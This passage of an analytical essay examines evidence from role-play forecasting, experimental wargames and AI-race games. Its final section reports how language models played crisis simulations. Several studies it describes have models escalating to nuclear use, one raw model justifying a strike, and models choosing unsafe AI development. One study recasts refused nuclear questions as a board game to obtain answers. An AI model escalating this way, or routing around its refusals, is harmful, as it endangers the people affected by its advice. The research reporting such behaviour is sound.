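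Schelling's argument about moves that would never occur to the analyst can't explain the gap either, because Green's forecasters all had a list that included the actual decision. The role-players were better at predicting which of the listed decisions the parties would reach. Perhaps a person reading alone underestimates how much a stubborn colleague, a deadline or an insulting first offer can change a negotiation, but Green's experiments weren't designed to separate such causes.

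The finding casts doubt on forecasts from exercises without an opposing team, such as RAND's Two Moonshots. Players who discuss how Beijing would respond are imagining a role, much as the naval students did, and the students' forecasts were right only 31 per cent of the time. Adding a team to play China, even an inexpert one, might improve RAND's forecasts of Beijing's decisions more than adding another China specialist to the American side.

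### Did the game theorists use game theory?

Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem. That definition is fair for a manager deciding whom to hire, but a study that uses it doesn't test the mathematics itself.

Green asked the game theorists how they had reached each forecast, then had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10 for how much they applied game theory. The average was 2.2, but this is a rough figure because most answers were brief and the raters often disagreed. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In 2005 Green conceded that there was no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model, and that "game theory, as opposed to game-theorist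 knowledge" remained formally untested.

Green answers that the game theorists knew he was testing game theory, and would presumably have built models if they had expected models to help. This is only partly convincing, because they were unpaid volunteers who spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and a serious model can take months. Those who spent longer were no more accurate, but comparing 20 minutes with an hour doesn't show whether a month would help.

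Some game theorists refused to take part because they thought the task was a misuse of their subject. One wrote that Green hadn't given enough information about "preferences and institutions" to identify a model. This objection may be the most useful result for anyone who models the AI race, because a single payoff can decide which game the parties are in. A theorist who has to guess the payoffs from a short description may reason perfectly and still predict the wrong decision. It isn't clear that analysts of Beijing's intentions are better informed than Green's volunteers were.

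Armstrong thought the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. They had volunteered, could take as long as they liked, and knew Green would publish their names, whereas many of the students were in a class and may not have taken the exercise seriously. He also recalculated the averages, leaving out each of the five conflicts in turn. Role-play stayed between 56 and 69 per cent, and the game theorists between 22 and 33, so no single conflict produced the result.

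Armstrong was not a neutral judge of the study. His own data made up much of the role-play evidence, and he had assured Green in advance, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this himself, explaining that he expected reviewers to reject such an unwelcome finding. The arithmetic is easy to check, but his judgment that the study was sound should count for less than an outsider's.

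In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to the commentators that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion. He also suggested that if game theory can't forecast, its other uses may be ill founded too. This goes too far, because the results of a model such as Roussel and colleagues' follow from its assumptions whether or not anyone can predict what the US government will do. Green's criticism does apply when someone uses a payoff matrix to predict that states will race.

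Green's choice of conflicts is a harder problem. He used only eight, chosen from those he could find good information about. In a 2007 paper, Erev, Roth and colleagues pointed out that a single well-chosen example can show that a theory sometimes fails, but judging how useful the theory is as a general approximation would take something closer to a random sample of conflicts. Green checked for one kind of bias by splitting his conflicts into those that game theorists found easy and those they found hard. Compared with the game theorists' forecasts, role-play reduced errors by 49 per cent in the easy half and 45 per cent in the hard half. He therefore doesn't seem to have picked only conflicts that game theorists forecast badly, though his sample could still be missing whole types of conflict.

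Green asked advocates of game theory to replicate the work. As of December 2026, neither they nor any other independent team appears to have done so. The 2011 study of imagined roles is the closest follow-up, and Green and Armstrong ran it themselves. An effect of 30 points is too large to dismiss, but these two collaborators produced nearly all the evidence for it.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

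Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them to talks. The options were that Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released more water, and nine of ten student groups got this right.

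It is encouraging that students playing two military dictatorships did not end up at war, since Pauly's Stanford undergraduates had been more willing than officials to use nuclear weapons. But six of the eight game theorists were also right, and the two methods would have been almost equally accurate if one student group had chosen differently. Green's experiments therefore give little reason to prefer role-play to game theorists for conflicts between governments. The large gap between the methods comes from conflicts involving companies, unions and employees.

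Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. The students did well despite having little in common with the people they played, perhaps because most people have some experience of arguing about money or status at work, but few have any experience of governing China. Green recruited ten experienced negotiators, managers and mediators for two runs of the nurses' dispute. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both picked the right outcome when he asked how the dispute would have ended. Two groups are too few to show whether expertise helps.

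The lists of options limit the comparison more than the choice of players does. Green or Armstrong wrote most of the lists after the conflict was over, when they knew which decision had to be included. The role-players had the list while they played and knew they would have to match their decision to it. An AI exercise with free-form actions has no such list. A guide for intelligence analysts on the blog Sources and Methods (2013) recommends letting players improvise instead of choosing from a list, which is sensible if the aim is to discover new moves. But the 62 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an improvised move would come true.

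Green's players also faced a much smaller task. They had to reach one decision, usually in a single session, and nobody had to rule on its consequences. An AI exercise strings together many decisions over several imagined years, and a facilitator decides what each one achieves. If players get each decision right 62 per cent of the time, and an outcome depends on five decisions with independent errors, the chance of getting all five right is 0.62⁵, or about 9 per cent, even if the facilitator never makes a mistake. Real decisions are not independent, and different paths can lead to the same ending, but accuracy on one negotiation still doesn't carry over to a whole scenario.

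The results support running an exercise many times. A single role-play was right 62 per cent of the time, whereas the most common decision among all the groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts. An outcome that only a minority of groups reach can also be informative. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which the parties broke off their contract. Role-players broke it off in 42 per cent of cases, while people judging alone put the chance of this at 12 per cent. Someone who had run the role-play once would probably have seen an agreement and dismissed the risk. The AI Futures Project's single run of Optimal China could be misleading in the same way.

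No one can score an exercise about superintelligence in this way until the events happen or fail to happen. Organisers could still score role-play on smaller decisions that governments will make within months, such as whether the Netherlands will tighten its export controls on chipmaking machines, or what the G7's finance ministers will agree about AI risks. They would have to list the options beforehand, have at least ten groups play the negotiation, and record the forecasts before the decision. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts, because hindsight cannot influence options written before the outcome is known.

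## The International Crisis Wargame and the dispute over wargames as evidence

Green could score his role-players' decisions because he already knew how each conflict had ended. Researchers can't do this for a nuclear crisis in which one side has hacked the other's launch systems, because no such crisis is on record. They can instead run an experimental wargame, in which they give every group of players the same crisis, change one fact for randomly chosen groups, and compare the groups.

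Random assignment matters because groups differ in more ways than anyone can list, from their politics to how tired they are. Over many runs, it spreads these differences roughly evenly between the groups with the change (the treatment) and those without it (the control), though any two groups will still differ. If the two sets of groups then behave very differently, the changed fact is the likely cause.

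### One crisis in four versions

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used the International Crisis Wargame to study how cyberweapons affect the risk of nuclear war. Their 580 players formed 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half of the players described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience.

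Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, an invented country with nuclear weapons and an equally strong neighbour called Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and announced that it now ruled there. In the second, Other State invaded Our State and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

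Schneider and colleagues varied two facts about the command systems that governments use to order nuclear launches. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way into Other State's command system that would probably stop it from launching for a while. Some teams had a "vulnerability", meaning Other State had the same kind of access to their system. A team could have either, both or neither, so the game had four versions. This design uses teams efficiently because each one counts in two comparisons, one about exploits and one about vulnerabilities.

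Everything else stayed the same. The facilitator read from a script and could not add to it. Each team wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions, then each player filled in a survey about the reasons for these choices. Nobody played Other State or ruled on whether a plan had worked, and the invasion happened regardless of what a team had done about the uprising. Playing both scenarios took about three hours.

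The results suggested that the exploit was more dangerous than the vulnerability. Many analysts had worried most about the vulnerability, because a government that may soon lose the ability to launch has a reason to launch at once.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert during the uprising | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
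| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons during the uprising. After the invasion, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, that was nine or ten teams. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all of them would come from the half of the teams that had one would be less than 1 in 500.

The other differences are less certain. The figures of 21 and 11 per cent probably represent about six teams and three, a difference that could easily be luck. Teams with and without an exploit also differed in their use of nuclear alerts during the uprising, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

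Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the invasion included attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, 39 meant to hack its command system. But the handout had told teams with an exploit that it had a high probability of success, so relying on it wasn't necessarily overconfident. The teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. A little over 30 per cent of them included such a cyberattack in their plans for the invasion, although their handout said they had no access to Other State's command system.

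Some vulnerable teams responded by automating the decision to launch their weapons or handing it to lower-level commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State successfully attacked the command system, even without a nuclear attack. After the invasion, more than 80 per cent of the teams with an exploit chose to launch that kind of cyberattack. If one of them had faced a team with such orders, the cyberattack could have started a nuclear war. Nobody played Other State, so the teams never discovered this danger.

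### SIGNAL and the last round

A second experimental game, SIGNAL, does have live opponents. Three players each run an invented country on a map and compete for resources, infrastructure and territory over five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Fixed rules determine the result of every move, so the game needs no facilitator, and strangers can play it online in about an hour.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to test whether low-yield nuclear weapons, and others designed to disable electronics, make nuclear war more likely. The nuclear powers had only ordinary high-yield weapons in 209 games and also had the new weapons in another 216. The odds of nuclear use were only 2 per cent higher in the games with the new weapons, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

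This doesn't show that the weapons are harmless, because an effect that would matter a great deal to a government could go undetected even in 425 games. Reddie and Goldblum's statistical model implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of the games without the new types. With them, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 64 to 81 per cent, given the margin of error.

Another problem was that players knew the fifth round was the last, so nobody could punish a late attack. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, the odds of nuclear use were 24 per cent higher with the new weapons, but the difference could still have been due to chance. In their survey, which presented people with similar situations, the new weapons significantly increased escalation. Goldblum and Reddie later told a wider audience that they had found "some support" for the theory that low-yield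 weapons make nuclear use more likely, which is a fair summary of the survey but somewhat overstates the game's results.

Nuclear use was also much more common in SIGNAL, where it occurred in about 73 per cent of games, than in the International Crisis Wargame, where 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons at the height of an invasion. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that the designers made a nuclear attack cost about as much as other military moves. They wanted players to develop their own norms and thought a built-in penalty would bias the result. But real leaders inherit a norm against nuclear use that goes back to 1945, so leaving it out also affects the result. Some players fired nuclear weapons at random.

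Neither percentage is a usable estimate of what real governments would do. Experimenters can reply that they need only the difference between treatment and control, which may hold even when both rates are wrong.

### From a better survey to a real cabinet

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, including Schneider, argue that people behave more realistically in wargames than in other research settings. They reason that wargames are more immersive, that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do, and that players interact and face the consequences of their decisions.

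These reasons all compare wargames with other methods. Tecott accepts that a wargame may be more realistic than a survey, but points out that it may still not be realistic enough to support conclusions about real governments. A particular game's value as evidence therefore depends on how much of each quality it has.

There is some evidence that players are immersed in the game. In an online run of the International Crisis Wargame, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who received identical material as a survey. This shows that players were paying attention, but not that they felt anything like the stress of a real crisis. Tecott doubts that players would think as policymakers do when cities and millions of lives are at stake. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios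 when they have not been used in war since 1945, and points to the political difficulty of using them, which scenarios leave out.

Random assignment partly answers this objection. Suppose that the lack of real stakes makes every team 5 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons, whether or not it has an exploit. Both rates would then be too high, but the difference between them would be correct. The difference would be wrong if real stakes also change how people see the exploit. A minister whose children live in the capital may trust a "high probability of success" much less than a player does, in which case the game exaggerates the exploit's effect.

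Elite players are hard to recruit in the numbers an experiment needs. The International Crisis Wargame mixed officials and officers with graduate students and technologists, and only 27 per cent of its players had government experience. SIGNAL drew many of its players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences between games where more players reported relevant expertise and games where fewer did, which suggests that ordinary players may be good enough, although past work in national security is very different from advising a president.

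Even real officials may be poor stand-ins for foreign ones, because an American general has no special insight into how a Chinese general would respond. The International Crisis Wargame avoids this problem by studying only the players' own side and using invented countries. When Schneider and colleagues asked players whether they had thought of a particular country, 59 per cent said yes. Their answers ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela, so no single stereotype could have produced the results. In an exercise that names China, a shared stereotype of China could affect the results.

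Interaction changed some decisions. One player reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" them as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A survey of individuals would have counted that player as a vote for a nuclear strike, but the team chose restraint. The players interacted only with their own colleagues, though, whereas in Green and Armstrong's experiments the forecasts improved when people argued with the other parties to the conflict. SIGNAL, by contrast, has real opponents but only one person for each country, so it can't show bureaucratic friction.

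The International Crisis Wargame's greatest weakness is that players don't face the consequences of their decisions. A team that hacked Other State's command system never learned whether the hack had worked, and its choices during the uprising had no effect on the invasion. The game barely meets Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' own definition of a wargame, which requires outcomes to follow from players' decisions. Schneider and colleagues were concerned that players would treat their single move as if nothing would follow it. They were partly reassured because many teams planned what they would do if Other State responded in a certain way, and some saved their exploit for later. These players were evidently thinking ahead, but they had to imagine how Other State would respond.

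### Who decides what happens next

When players' moves have consequences, a person or a rule has to decide what they are. Tecott's complaint about adjudicators who steer a game is especially serious for research, because later readers of the record may take an escalation staged for students as evidence of how players behave. Goldblum and Reddie add that referees could steer a game towards a result that justifies a sponsor's weapons programme. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), an explainer from the Hoover Institution, acknowledges that organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and have leaked results that helped their cause.

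SIGNAL's fixed rules prevent anyone from improvising a convenient result. The rules still reflect the designers' judgement, but that judgement is the same for every player, and critics can read it in the manual. For games that involve fighting, Tecott suggests that adjudicators could borrow from campaign analysis, which uses models to estimate how a military operation might unfold, instead of making rough guesses between moves. This would help with a blockade of Taiwan, because analysts know something about ships and missiles, but it would help less with deciding whether a year of safety research makes a superintelligence controllable.

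Tecott also objects that findings from one scenario may not carry over to another. The International Crisis Wargame's own two scenarios are an example. During the uprising, 45 per cent of the teams that had only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had a vulnerability. The pattern disappeared after the invasion, a more severe crisis, when 92 per cent of the teams with both used their exploit, compared with 82 per cent of those with an exploit alone. Someone who saw only the uprising results could conclude that mutual vulnerability deters cyberattacks.

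One reply is that a pattern that holds across many scenarios deserves more trust, even without a control group. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider describes a series of games at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players changed over the years, but the way players used cyber operations stayed remarkably consistent. Such a series can't isolate a cause as an experiment can, but it makes it unlikely that one peculiar scenario produced the pattern. Players and designers from the same country may still share the same assumptions in every game.

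### Explaining and predicting

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend using wargames to explain why an outcome occurred rather than to predict outcomes, and PolicyEd gives the same advice. Tecott finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument and thinks the advice may undersell wargames. If a game identifies what causes a behaviour, it should help predict that behaviour when the cause is present. A well-designed experiment with many runs ought to change researchers' estimates of what is likely, although nobody should forecast a war from a single game.

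Tecott seems right about this. Anyone who claims that exploits encourage nuclear use is predicting, even without giving a percentage, that a crisis will be more dangerous if one side has such an exploit than if neither does. A researcher who refuses to make even that prediction has learned only about the people who played the game.

The case for the cautious view is stronger when a game has few runs. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such a game is valuable for showing how and why players decide, as well as what they decide, so the discussion afterwards is essential. But people aren't always right about their own reasons. In the uprising scenario, about 60 per cent of the players whose team had only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. The control group, whose teams had neither a vulnerability nor an exploit, gave reason to doubt that explanation,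 because both groups put their nuclear forces on alert equally often, 28 per cent of the time.

### What control costs

Internal validity is the degree to which a study correctly identifies causes within its own setting. Designers usually have to give up some realism to achieve it. If an opponent can do anything, every run is different, and researchers need many more runs to detect the effect of the one fact they changed. They can avoid this problem by removing the opponent, but then they lose part of what they wanted to study.

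| | International Crisis Wargame | SIGNAL | Intelligence Rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on each side | 4 to 6 | 1 | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Live opponent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides results | Nobody | Fixed rules | Facilitator and dice |
| Available moves | Sixteen listed actions and a written plan | Cards, plus free negotiation | Free-form actions |
| Runs with a control group | Yes | Yes | No |

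Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues that tight rules needn't stifle imagination, because chess players are creative within very strict ones. SIGNAL supports this up to a point. Its players could move only by playing cards, but in their negotiations they proposed agreements never to use nuclear weapons first and asked for protection under another country's arsenal. In the International Crisis Wargame, teams detailed schemes for automatic retaliation in their written plans. Designers can therefore leave one part of a game open and keep the rest fixed. But they have to choose that part beforehand, so they may rule out a move that would have surprised them.

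Control can also reveal events that would otherwise leave no trace. If a state threatens retaliation and its rival does nothing, historians can rarely tell whether the threat worked or the rival had never planned to attack. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game, Tantalus, that separates these cases. Players first choose an action, then see any threats from other players, and may change that choice if a threat concerns it. The game therefore records what they would have done without the threat.

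In 394 games with 1,090 players, threats deterred cyberattacks about as well as they deterred conventional attacks. Threats to retaliate with cyberweapons were less effective than nuclear threats. Players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack, apparently because they considered such attacks inevitable.

One weakness is that players who have just read a threat may take the pause to reconsider as a hint to change their minds, much as the facilitator's secret question about cheating may prompt players in Intelligence Rising. Booth and Reddie answer general doubts about external validity by saying that, to some extent, the alternative is no data at all, which is a good reason to run the game but doesn't make the data more accurate.

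### Experiments on AI competition

Some experiments already include AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security institutions. Rautenbach proposes giving only some players AI systems to advise them during a nuclear crisis. Both designs concern governments' use of AI in a crisis rather than the competition to build it, which is the subject of the AI race exercises.

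*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closer to the race itself. Randomly matched pairs of people represented rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. Whoever had taken the most development steps at the end won technological supremacy. Falling behind led people to develop unsafely. The game lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, so players couldn't be sure which round was the last, which reduces the problem that SIGNAL had with its ending.

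This game has two listed moves and one person on each side, so it is close to a payoff matrix that people play repeatedly. It can test whether players race when they are behind, but they can't negotiate inspections, attack a data centre or lose an election. In Intelligence Rising, the sides that fell behind often attacked the leader. That is compatible with this game's result, since players who can't attack may cut corners instead.

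*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) compared people who thought they faced a human with people who thought they faced various kinds of AI. Participants escalated against the supposed human and held back against an AI described as optimising. Some were told only that they had "an opponent", which helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of how the opponent played. The researchers assigned descriptions to whole sessions instead of randomising individuals, so some of the difference could reflect who happened to be online.

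As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experimental wargame in which teams representing governments race each other to build advanced AI. Such a game could borrow the four-version design of the International Crisis Wargame, varying whether a team is ahead or behind and whether it can reliably inspect its rival's safety research. Each team would need a live opponent and several players with different jobs. Fixed rules would have to set the chance that a system is safe, so that facilitators could not favor teams that can inspect their rivals.

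The experiment could fail if researchers measured an outcome that rarely varies. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over an imminent danger. If no team did so in any of the four versions, the researchers would find no difference on that measure, even if inspections had made teams much more careful earlier on. They would do better to measure something that varies more, such as the share of resources each team spends on safety research. Schneider and colleagues faced the same difficulty because no team used nuclear weapons during the uprising, but they could still compare how often teams put their forces on alert. Detecting a change in rare endings also requires many games. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in treaties from 30 to 50 per cent of games, researchers would need about 93 games in each of the two groups they compared.

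Researchers could also vary the countries' names. Half of the groups would play the United States and China, and the other half would play Our State and Other State with identical resources, rules and odds. In tests of early maps for SIGNAL, even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played. If teams called China were more cautious or more obedient than teams called Other State, the difference would come from the players' ideas about China. This would test one of the more surprising patterns in Intelligence Rising, where players made the Chinese government so careful that the game's facilitators became less afraid of a Chinese victory.

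## Language models as players

An experiment would need about 186 games, with several people on each team, to detect a 20-point rise in AI treaties. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play that many games in far less time. A researcher gives a model the briefing a human player would read, asks for a move, and repeats the game with one detail changed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) argues that models could play thousands of crisis games, producing data that would otherwise require decades of history or prohibitively expensive experiments with people.

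Unlike a person, a model can also face the same decision twice without remembering its first answer. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues returned a model to positions from earlier games in 1,536 cases, changing the story but keeping the rules, and asked for a new move. Models can do jobs other than playing, too. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a free program in which people or models can do everything from writing the scenario to analysing the result, and tried it on a tabletop exercise about an AI incident.

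Researchers use games played by language models to predict what human officials would do and to study how the models would act if governments relied on them. A model that behaves nothing like an official is useless for predicting officials' decisions, but a government that plans to take the model's advice still needs to know how it behaves.

### Eight nations and 48 teams of experts

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations, named after colours and loosely based on real ones. The same model played all eight in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences. Five models each played three opening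 situations ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

On an escalation scale, a peaceful action scored −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began without an attack. All five models built up their armed forces, and none significantly de-escalated. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2 per cent of their actions. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, once justified using nuclear weapons with "We have it! Let's use it" and used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

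No people played this game. Rivera and colleagues note that humans tend to be more cautious in similar games, but their design gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, and a human player given that goal might also have rearmed. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the teams had to respond to a China that either wanted calm or sought to escalate. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material. In each simulated game, one model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, and each version of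 the set-up had 80 games.

China's posture affected the experts' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no measurable effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern. This is the most encouraging result for simulated players, because experimenters mainly want to know how changing a condition affects the outcome.

The models matched the experts less closely on individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. Among teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 73 to 86 per cent of the simulated teams took aggressive ones after the misfire, compared with 65 per cent of the expert teams.

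GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. The first priority was to protect American service members, and this may have outweighed the others.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear action more severe than the model had chosen, and the rival couldn't tell it was an accident.

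Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear war broke out in three, though in two of them an accident caused the final escalation. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. If its six wins had been spread at random over those 12 games, there would be a 3 per cent chance that none fell in the four without a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

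The high rate of nuclear use is harder to interpret. Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Making concessions was therefore usually a poor strategy. Rules also affect human players, who used nuclear weapons far more often in SIGNAL than in the International Crisis Wargame. Because there are no results from people playing Payne's game, it is impossible to tell how much of the 95 per cent rate is due to the models rather than the rules.

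Payne based the two leaders on the early Cold War. One is a young, Harvard-educated president and the other a party leader of humble origins, so a model could easily recognise them as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne points out that each model played both sides and that the three models behaved very differently. This shows that the Cold War setting didn't determine their moves, but it could still have made all three more likely to turn to nuclear weapons.

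Specialists on Russia made the opposite complaint about a model that played the country, finding it too measured. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which ChatGPT faced 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coastguard ships, complained to the United Nations and released staged footage of the boarding. The allies split over whether to keep pressuring Russia. But the model never made a nuclear threat or lashed out as the specialists thought the Kremlin might.

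Wolfe's instructions penalised escalation, while Payne's rules rewarded it. The games used different models, so the comparison is loose, but each produced roughly the behaviour its scoring favoured. An organiser could probably make a model playing Russia cautious or reckless by changing a few numbers in the scoring.

A language model can still make moves that an analyst has missed. The attachés, for example, had to deal with a legal claim that the model had made up. In RAND's exercises, a model playing China could at least refuse an American offer or demand something in return for accepting it. A refusal would test the Americans' plan, but it would not show what the Chinese government would do.

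### Do models predict what officials would do?

If small changes in a briefing alter a model's decisions, the results of thousands of runs may reflect little more than the briefing's wording. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth gave five models the Taiwan crisis and asked for free-form recommendations. Repeated answers to the same prompt often had little in common. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than repeating the same prompt did.

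Extra runs don't reduce the error caused by a simulation's wording unless the wording varies too. Suppose a model signs a treaty in about half of its games, and equally good wordings typically shift this rate by 10 percentage points. After 1,000 runs of one wording, random variation between runs adds an error of only about 1.6 points, but the estimate is still typically off by 10 points because of the wording. Spreading the same 1,000 runs over 20 wordings cuts the total error to about 2.7 points.

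The language of a prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the experiment presented the decision as a move in a board game. This produced answers, but a board-game player may launch a missile without an official's reasons to hesitate.

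*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found that prompts emphasising coercion halved the chance of a peaceful outcome in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Such emphasis might sway real officials too, but nobody knows whether it would sway them as much.

Pham and colleagues tested models on the two-company AI race game in which people who fell behind had turned to unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and brings a larger immediate reward. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two share them if they tie. A winner can then lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose unsafe development and has a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

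If both companies always develop safely for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If both always develop unsafely, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 7 when it is 90 per cent. A player who understood the game would therefore have good reason to respond to the risk. When the game came with a story about technology, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, always chose safe development regardless of the risk. With other stories and the same rules, it developed unsafely up to about a third of the time. It recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the game only 22 per cent of the time. Larger models probably keep track better, but a sensible-looking move from any model is weak evidence that it has understood the game.

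Models also vary less than people do. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but about half its sequences fit none of the patterns. Someone comparing only the averages would have picked it as the best substitute for people.

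Uniformity within a team is a more serious problem for studying bureaucratic friction. The simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' games gave short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted even when they were instructed to debate. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Human teams in the International Crisis Wargame, by contrast, could overrule a leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that using a separate model for each adviser might produce more disagreement, but this has not been shown.

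Newer models may respond too strongly to descriptions of the character they play. When GPT-5-nano played races between three to five companies with no such description, it developed unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. With a description of an executive who liked risk, the figures were 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. A sentence about character thus reversed the finding that companies develop unsafely more often when they fall behind. If the researcher has to write that sentence, the model's choices aren't independent evidence of how a real executive would behave.

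A third reason for doubt is that models may recall published material. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a system that replays the two world wars with language models. A model that reproduces the outbreak of the First World War may be recalling accounts of it from its training data. Green disguised the events he gave his forecasters, but this is less reliable with a model trained on far more history than any of them had read. Changing countries' names to colours may not be enough to prevent recall.

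The outcome of the AI race can't be in a language model's training data, but *AI 2027* or accounts of Intelligence Rising may be. If the model steals a rival's AI and invades Taiwan in a game, it may be repeating those stories, so its games shouldn't count as independent support for them.

Recent classroom exercises reduce this problem, because their results are less likely to be in a model's training data. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with American graduate students in four simulations from 2025 and 2026, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Players chose from three to six options at a time, so random choice would have matched the students' option 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models matched it 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

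That is a poor result, though students aren't officials and only one group played each role. A second group might also have disagreed with the first. A better test, as with human role-play, would score models on how well they predict decisions that governments have yet to make, using many wordings of each prompt. Until models pass such a test, they are better suited to finding flaws in a game's rules before people play than to replacing the players.

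### How models might act in a government's service

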